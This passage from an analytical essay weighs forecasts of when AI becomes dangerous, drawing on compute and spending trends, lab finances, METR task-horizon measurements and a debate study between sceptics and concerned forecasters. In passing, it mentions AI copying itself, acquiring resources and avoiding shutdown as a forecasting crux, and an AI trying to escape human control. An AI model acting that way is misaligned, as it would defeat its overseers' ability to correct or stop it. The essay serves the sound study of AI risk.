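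He also said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes future effects very different from past ones. That is a large exception, because Kokotajlo and Patel predict just such a discontinuity, an intelligence explosion. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, but that doesn't address the 2022 forecast, which was about an AI that nobody could switch off.

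A single event should not change anyone's view on this question much. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their view of where AI was going. By the same standard, a spectacular proof doesn't refute a thesis about adoption.

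### Marcus on reliability and novelty

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might fail financially. He argued that every company was using similar techniques and data, so none could keep a lead and competition would destroy profits. He also argued that language models were too unreliable for much of the work people wanted from them. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) considers both warnings correct. Prices have fallen, profits remain scarce, and several studies have found that firms get little return from AI.

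Low profits are a reason to doubt that spending will keep growing, but they are weak evidence of what the systems can do. Unreliability is more relevant, because an AI that makes a serious mistake every few hours will struggle with a project that takes months unless it can notice and correct its mistakes. Marcus acknowledges an argument that reliability is improving, but replies that it may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions investors are putting in. That is a weaker claim than saying language models can never be reliable.

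A proof of the Riemann hypothesis released on 20 November 2026 was a hard test of his doubts about novelty. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had produced it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the evening before the release asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off, and that he advised them not to be sure of such things anymore. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, and the organisation behind Lean itself confirmed the proof the day after its release, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t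 Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it brings general intelligence much closer. He gives three main reasons:

- Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. But earlier that autumn a model took 88 hours to solve another Millennium Prize problem, which leaves much less room for human guidance.
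- The work relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, which volunteers and researchers built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like it. This is his best point, and it fits Redwood Research's finding that AI can handle far longer tasks when a computer can cheaply check the results.
- He compares the proof to the 1997 victory of the chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalise to much else. The comparison is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and does office work.

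The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and learn from. Alpöge's fails that test because it would run to about 60,000 pages. (He first said it was over 250,000 pages, a figure that Marcus repeats, but later admitted that number was a joke.) Their view of what mathematics is for is reasonable, but it has little bearing on when AI will be dangerous, because a method that works can do harm whether or not anyone understands it.

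Results from 2026 contradict some older claims. In 2021 critics called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together pieces of text without understanding any of it. If that implies that they cannot produce important new results, it no longer holds. De Toffoli and Duede themselves list an AI disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and hundreds of further results in October. In 2024 Marcus made a narrower prediction, that methods a computer can verify would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and so far he has been right.

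The claim that progress needs new ideas is harder to judge. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling up to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Progress did not slow in 2026, and Todd found that all four existing sources of progress kept working. But companies were also looking for new methods throughout, so their success doesn't show that the old methods would have been enough.

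Someone can doubt that general intelligence is near and still think AI is dangerous. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) accuses the leading companies of doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without public consent. He worries little about extinction, because people are resilient and live all over the world, but he thinks things could get much worse.

### Seventy years of failed predictions

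Another argument for a later date is that confident predictions about AI have failed since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Many forecasters put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

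Speech recognition has a similar history. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s many researchers, himself included, thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and kept saying so for decades. Bill Gates's public predictions between 1997 and 2005 put mainstream speech recognition in 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Machines did eventually meet the expectations of the 1990s, but it took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology.

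A long list of failed predictions is weaker evidence for a later date than it looks. Every prediction that falls due before human-level AI first arrives must fail, so the list would look just as bad the day before it arrived. It is fairer to use the record to estimate a starting probability. If people began trying in 1956, they have had seventy years without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, then gives a chance of 1 in 72 for the next year and about 4% for the next three years.

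Recent evidence can then raise that figure. To go from 4% to 20%, a forecaster has to think the evidence is about six times as likely if human-level AI is close as if it isn't. Getting to 50% requires a ratio of about 24. After 2026, a ratio of six seems easy to justify, while 24 is harder to justify but not absurd.

Forecasts that start from measured trends belong only partly in the same class as Simon's. Simon had no series of measurements to extend, while today's forecasters can measure computing power, spending and time horizons, and find out within months if growth has stopped. But none of them has measured how much of these it takes to make AI dangerous, so that last step is a judgement like Simon's.

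Forecasts can also be judged by whether the predicted date keeps moving away, as it did in speech recognition. On this test, the record favours the forecasters of an early date. Legg and Kurzweil have kept to their dates for about a quarter of a century. Kokotajlo's median moved later for a while but has since moved earlier again, and the time remaining in Erdil's forecast has shrunk by much more than the time that has passed. This doesn't show that the dates are right, but it does make "always twenty years away" a poor description of forecasts in 2026.

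### What happened when the two sides talked

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would agree about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 if they listened to each other for long enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed, 11 of them sceptical and 11 concerned. The sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and two experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

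Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-on-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their median answers were:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
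| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely changed their estimates, and some of the changes had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap very well, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments.

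Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. Yet learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

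Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore expect at most a one-in-ten chance of it rising to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about events one at a time, so several surprises together might close more of the gap.

AI has since solved novel mathematical problems, on any ordinary reading, which was one of the events on their list. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and the concerned group only 10%, so both underestimated progress. But both also said it would hardly change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The sceptics' estimate would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's would be slightly lower if it happened, at 20% rather than about 24%.

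These numbers are rough. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on most of the conditional forecasts, and more time could change their answers a lot. The concerned group at first gave a 37% chance of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events before 2030. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the figure fell to 17%. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

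Much of the disagreement seems to come from different views of what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theories with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new. The groups also trusted different kinds of experts. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, the concerned group's estimate would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would not change. One of the five is Christiano, who by November 2026 was warning of a high risk of takeover within a few years.

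## Whether computing power and spending can keep growing

Forecasts of dangerous AI cluster before 2030 partly because the growth behind recent progress probably cannot last much longer. Companies have increased the computing power that goes into their largest models several-fold every year, and no industry can keep increasing its spending and its use of chips and electricity at that rate.

In the March 2025 essay that named four sources of progress, Benjamin Todd concluded that progress will slow a great deal unless AI becomes good enough by about 2030 to transform the economy or speed up its own development. He put the odds of the two outcomes at roughly 50:50, though he said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

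Suppose AI will become dangerous after one of the next ten tenfold increases in effective compute, with each equally likely. At Aschenbrenner's rate of one tenfold increase a year, the chance that AI becomes dangerous is 10% a year. If effective compute later only doubles each year, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 years and the chance drops to about 3% a year. Someone who reasons this way will consider a year in the 2020s most likely but still give substantial probability to the 2040s.

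Todd expected growth to become hard to sustain between 2028 and 2032. A training run costing about $10 billion seemed affordable in 2028, but another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that trillions. At the 2025 rate of sales, AI chips would use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but fifty times as many would be very hard. Researchers would also run short. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the whole field can't grow tenfold many more times.

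### What four more years would cost

Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Together, these two trends would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with the fivefold estimate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by five gives growth in effective compute of 17- or 18-fold a year, well above Aschenbrenner's tenfold.

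The fivefold figure is an average since 2020, and outsiders can't be sure the pace has held because companies now publish little about their newest models. The largest training run whose size Epoch AI knows was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

If training compute grows four to five times a year, it will have multiplied by 256 to 625 after four years. The table shows how this would change the cost of a training run that costs $1 billion today, if chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, which cuts the price of a calculation by about a third each year.

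| Yearly growth in training compute | Compute after four years | Cost after four years | Cost after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 39 times | $8 billion | $63 billion |
| Fourfold | 256 times | $52 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| Fivefold | 625 times | $127 billion | $16 trillion |

A few companies could probably afford to spend $52 billion or even $127 billion on one training run by 2030. But a $16 trillion run would cost about half of the yearly output of the United States. Falling chip prices cut the bill only about fivefold over four years.

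Prices may not keep falling for companies that rent their chips, either. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that rental prices used to drop by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. The rise is a sign of strong demand, but it also makes further increases in computing power more expensive.

### What scaling laws predict

Spending on this scale only makes sense if more computing power keeps producing better models. The best evidence that it will comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to past training runs. A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next fragment of text. The best-known version, the Chinchilla formula of 2022, looks like this:

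loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Both exponents are about 0.3, so a tenfold increase in N roughly halves the second term, and a tenfold increase in D roughly halves the third. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so halving both terms takes about a hundred times as much compute, and halving them again takes another hundredfold increase.

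*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, counts scaling laws among the informative inputs to forecasts. But scaling laws predict loss, which is a model's average prediction error over all kinds of text. The ability to break into a computer network or help someone grow a pathogen makes almost no difference to that average, so two models could have nearly the same loss and differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

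A forecaster therefore also has to estimate how ability depends on computing power. Whitfill and colleagues studied this relationship in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and training compute varies. They compared compute with time horizon, which they mostly inferred from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation across roughly a 10,000-fold range of compute. The curve flattened a little at the top, and the study covered only two families. This is decent evidence that general ability at software tasks rises smoothly with compute, but there is no comparable curve for the ability to take over a data centre.

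Reinforcement learning may scale much less well than training on text. Toby Ord calculated that getting an improvement the size of one GPT generation from it alone would take a million times as much total training compute. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptical forum essay from late 2025, cites this as a warning that people were ignoring. Todd found that reinforcement learning kept working in 2026 anyway, which suggests that some of the gains come from better methods and practice tasks. Ord's calculation could still be right about the gains from adding compute alone.

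### How much room is left

Training compute has grown much faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. AI companies have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips and training for longer, but neither can increase indefinitely.

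At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

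After that, the leading companies can't grow much faster than the industry as a whole. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of what the world now produces. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI also rejects the idea of a "wall" in 2029, since chips will keep improving and companies can go on training new models with a fixed amount of computing power.

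Growth from longer training runs will end sooner. Training time for leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond nine months, a company would do better to wait for better chips and methods. Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies make up the difference by using more chips at once.

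Construction time is another reason to expect a slowdown. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but a very large data centre takes two to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors also want to see returns from one round of spending before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to this cycle. That would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035.

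So far the delay hasn't shown up in OpenAI's budget. The 2025 estimate started with the company's spending on computing growing about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. This is only a weak test, because the longest delays begin when spending is several times higher than that.

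The need for electricity has mostly slowed data centre construction rather than stopped it. AI already uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Yet Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the doubling time will lengthen to at least eleven months.

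In April 2026 several news outlets reported that developers would delay or cancel half of the data-centre capacity planned for the United States that year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, called such claims "quite amusing". Smaller delays are real, though, and Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

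Training data is probably the least urgent of these limits. Todd expected there to be enough text for the training runs of 2028, and models can also generate training data. For example, a developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and use them to train the next model. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of text would probably shift progress further towards mathematics and programming rather than end it.

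### Revenue and debt

AI spending has so far grown faster than most people predicted. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count.

But these companies' operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover all of this spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, and their operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter, and it did. The four largest cloud companies had a combined shortfall of about $25 billion that quarter, according to *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), a report on the Chinese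 financial news site 中财网.

The companies are covering the shortfall with outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. A company can spend more cash than it takes in and still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. All five companies were still profitable in June. But further growth depends on lenders and shareholders, whose patience is limited. In October, after disappointing results and record spending, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in one day, cutting its market value by $500 billion. In the same week, Microsoft reported that demand for its computing power still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

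Whether investors stay patient depends largely on what customers pay for AI. Revenue has grown faster than either side expected in a 2025 exchange about short timelines. One sceptic pointed out that Anthropic expected only $34.5 billion of revenue in 2027, which hardly suggested that AGI was near. Todd replied that such figures were consistent with his own expectation that AI revenue would grow two- to fourfold a year. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, and by the end of October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

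That growth is now slowing. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Over a year, the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the third-quarter rate by less than five. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the two quarters. So Marcus was right that competition would push prices down, but heavier use outweighed this many times over, since total revenue still rose by more than $5 billion.

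Anthropic has signed about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion falls due in the year from October 2026, and roughly $380 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year. Revenue of twice the October rate would comfortably cover that average. But the payments grow far more slowly than training costs, which have risen 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, but the existing ones are too small to continue that trend.

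### What a financial shock would do to the dates

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that a crash would be a strong sign that people had been too optimistic about AI. I think that would depend on what caused the crash.

If customers stopped paying because the systems didn't work, the essay would be right. If a crash came from higher interest rates, or from competition that wiped out profits while the systems kept improving, it would be weak evidence of what AI can do, though it would still leave companies with less money for computing power.

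Two years of flat spending would delay the growth of AI computing power by about ten months, and halving spending for two years would delay it by about fifteen. The world's stock of this computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, so chips less than a year old provide about two thirds of the total. If spending stayed flat while chips kept improving by 49% a year, the stock would double in the first year and reach about 3.5 times its starting size after two. If it kept tripling each year, it would be nine times as large after two years and would pass 3.5 times after about fourteen months, ten months sooner than with flat spending. These estimates ignore chips that wear out, and a severe crash could cut spending by more than half.

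A lasting slowdown matters much more. Whitfill and colleagues assume that an AI's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come only from computing power spent on experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, their model reduces to one equation:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of total research compute

The constant c is estimated from data for 2018–2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so its doubling time lengthens from seven months to fourteen. Under OpenAI's own 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them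 has to happen after growth slows.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts a milder effect, in which limits on computing power slow the growth of time horizons somewhat but companies partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

The seven-year delay also depends on an assumption that Kokotajlo would reject. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, extra researchers, human or artificial, do nothing to improve algorithms, which rules out the feedback loop known as a "software-only singularity". They say their forecast holds only until such a loop begins. A shortage of money or chips after 2028 may come too late to matter much if AI can largely replace human researchers by then. Otherwise, the shortage could push a forecast for 2029 well into the 2030s.

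## Whether the trend in task length will hold

Many forecasters use METR's time horizon to measure what the computing power and money going into AI produce. Saying that AI can do tasks that take a skilled person two days seems to show how close it is to replacing a researcher, which a benchmark score of 80% doesn't. Time horizons have also grown at a fairly steady exponential rate since 2019, so the trend is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart and is easy to extend to 2029.

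### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to attempt each task. They have about five years of experience on average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes about three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A computer scores the attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much.

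AI models then attempt the same tasks, several times each. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes people, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into a probability. METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.86, a realistic value, the model has a 77% chance of success on a four-hour task and a 23% chance on a 64-hour one.

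A 16-hour horizon means that an AI can replace 16 hours of human labour with a 50% success rate, as METR (2026) explained in January. It doesn't mean that the AI can work on its own for 16 hours, and the AI usually works much faster than a person. A task must be one connected piece of work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

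### The measurements so far

In 2019, GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over this period (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and repaired or removed some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times on the old and new sets:

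| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress has clearly been faster since 2024 on either set of tasks, but it is hard to tell how much faster. METR cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mostly because it had changed the tasks. With the new set, its task-length estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which makes the trend line between them steeper.

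The next few models reached the limit of what these tasks could measure. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When it published that result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

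METR therefore rebuilt the test with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information.

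### Extending the line to 2029

METR's forecasts focus on tasks that take one work-month, or 167 hours. New employees often take about that long to learn a job well enough to be useful, so an AI with this horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* doesn't rule out that such an AI could transform society or cause a catastrophe, even at 50% reliability. A work-year, about 2,000 hours, is a more demanding milestone.

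A work-month is 10.4 times as long as the 16-hour horizon of March 2026, so reaching it would take 3.4 doublings. A work-year is 125 times as long, which would take seven doublings. The table also gives dates for 80% reliability, assuming that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was in 2025.

| Doubling time | Work-month, 50% | Work-year, 50% | Work-month, 80% | Work-year, 80% |
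|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | early 2028 | spring 2030 | mid-2029 | summer 2031 |
| Four months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 | early 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 | summer 2027 | mid-2028 |

Whether 2029 looks early or late for dangerous AI depends largely on how fast AI's task horizon doubles. If it doubles every seven months, it would reach nearly four work-months by April 2029, when the period covered by the 2022 forecast ends. If it doubles every four months, it would reach almost five work-years by then.

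The starting point matters less than the doubling time. Starting instead from a 40-hour week in November 2026 moves each 50% date for the four- and seven-month rates by at most about three months. METR made the same point with older numbers, estimating that halving a model's measured horizon would delay month-long tasks by about seven months, while doubling the doubling time would delay them by almost five years.

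### Which pace to expect

Growth over the past year fits the faster pace better. The horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes in late 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026, which is 2.9 doublings, or one every four months. Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. An April article in Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, calculated that a doubling time of six or seven months would bring week-long tasks in 2027. AI reached that length earlier, but METR measured it on a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

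There is good reason to doubt that this pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before, and expects a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. AI companies used to use little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the total, it can't grow much faster than the total. METR had already raised the possibility in 2025 that training models to act as agents would give only a one-time boost.

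Forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour task horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

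The speedup may also be limited to some kinds of task. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI progress, but these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a machine-learning test in which models cannot use external tools.

A doubling time of four months seems a better guess than seven for 2027, but a worse one for the years after that. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026, and doubles every four months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, AI would reach tasks that take a person a year of work around May 2029.

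### Reliability

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work. A contributor to *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in Marcus's newsletter, puts the threshold for autonomous commercial use between 95% and 99.9%. The contributor considers a 50% success rate already transformative when a person checks each result and discards the failures.

METR's main reply is that the trend looks much the same at higher reliability. In 2025, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. If that continues, requiring 80% reliability only delays each milestone by a little over two doublings.

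Much higher reliability would take longer, and nobody knows how much longer. METR can't measure 99% horizons, because it would need a great many short tasks with almost no errors in them. One can extend the logistic curve, but *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a different rule. In its simplest form, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h). For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two rules give:

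| Required success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| 95% | 30 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

On the logistic curve, AI would complete tasks that take a person a working month with 99% reliability in late 2029 if task length doubles every four months, and in 2032 if it doubles every seven. Someone who thinks AI only becomes dangerous when it hardly ever fails therefore has reason to forecast a later date, even if the trend holds.

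Running a model again on the same task helps less than it would if failures were random. METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts therefore could not have raised its success rate much above two thirds. If failures were random, a second attempt alone would raise a 50% success rate to 75%. However, people can learn which kinds of task a model always gets right and rely on it for those.

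How much reliability matters also depends on the type of danger. A company that automates research can discard failed experiments, but an AI trying to escape human control might not get a second chance, because people could notice the first attempt and shut the AI down.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, come with clear instructions and results that a program can score. To see how much this matters, METR rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation is novel, whether it changes while the agent is working and whether a mistake could be irreversible. The average task of a minute or more had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. The task of writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

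Each extra feature that made a task messier lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after accounting for the task's length. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. This suggests that messiness delays AI by a fixed amount and doesn't slow the trend. The evidence is weaker for research itself, which is messier than any task in the set.

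Background knowledge also makes a large difference to how long a task takes. METR tested models on real changes to its own code and timed both the code's maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the models failed all 30 attempts. Since METR mostly times outsiders, a task it counts as 16 hours might take an experienced employee only one to three.

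The November 2026 tests included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

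These results seriously undermine reading a one-week horizon as "AI can do a week of a researcher's job", but they don't show that the gap is permanent. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar exponential rates from very different levels, so judgement could improve in the same way, some years behind. Nobody can tell whether the gap is closing until METR has repeated the November tests on several generations of models.

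### Few long tasks and rough human times

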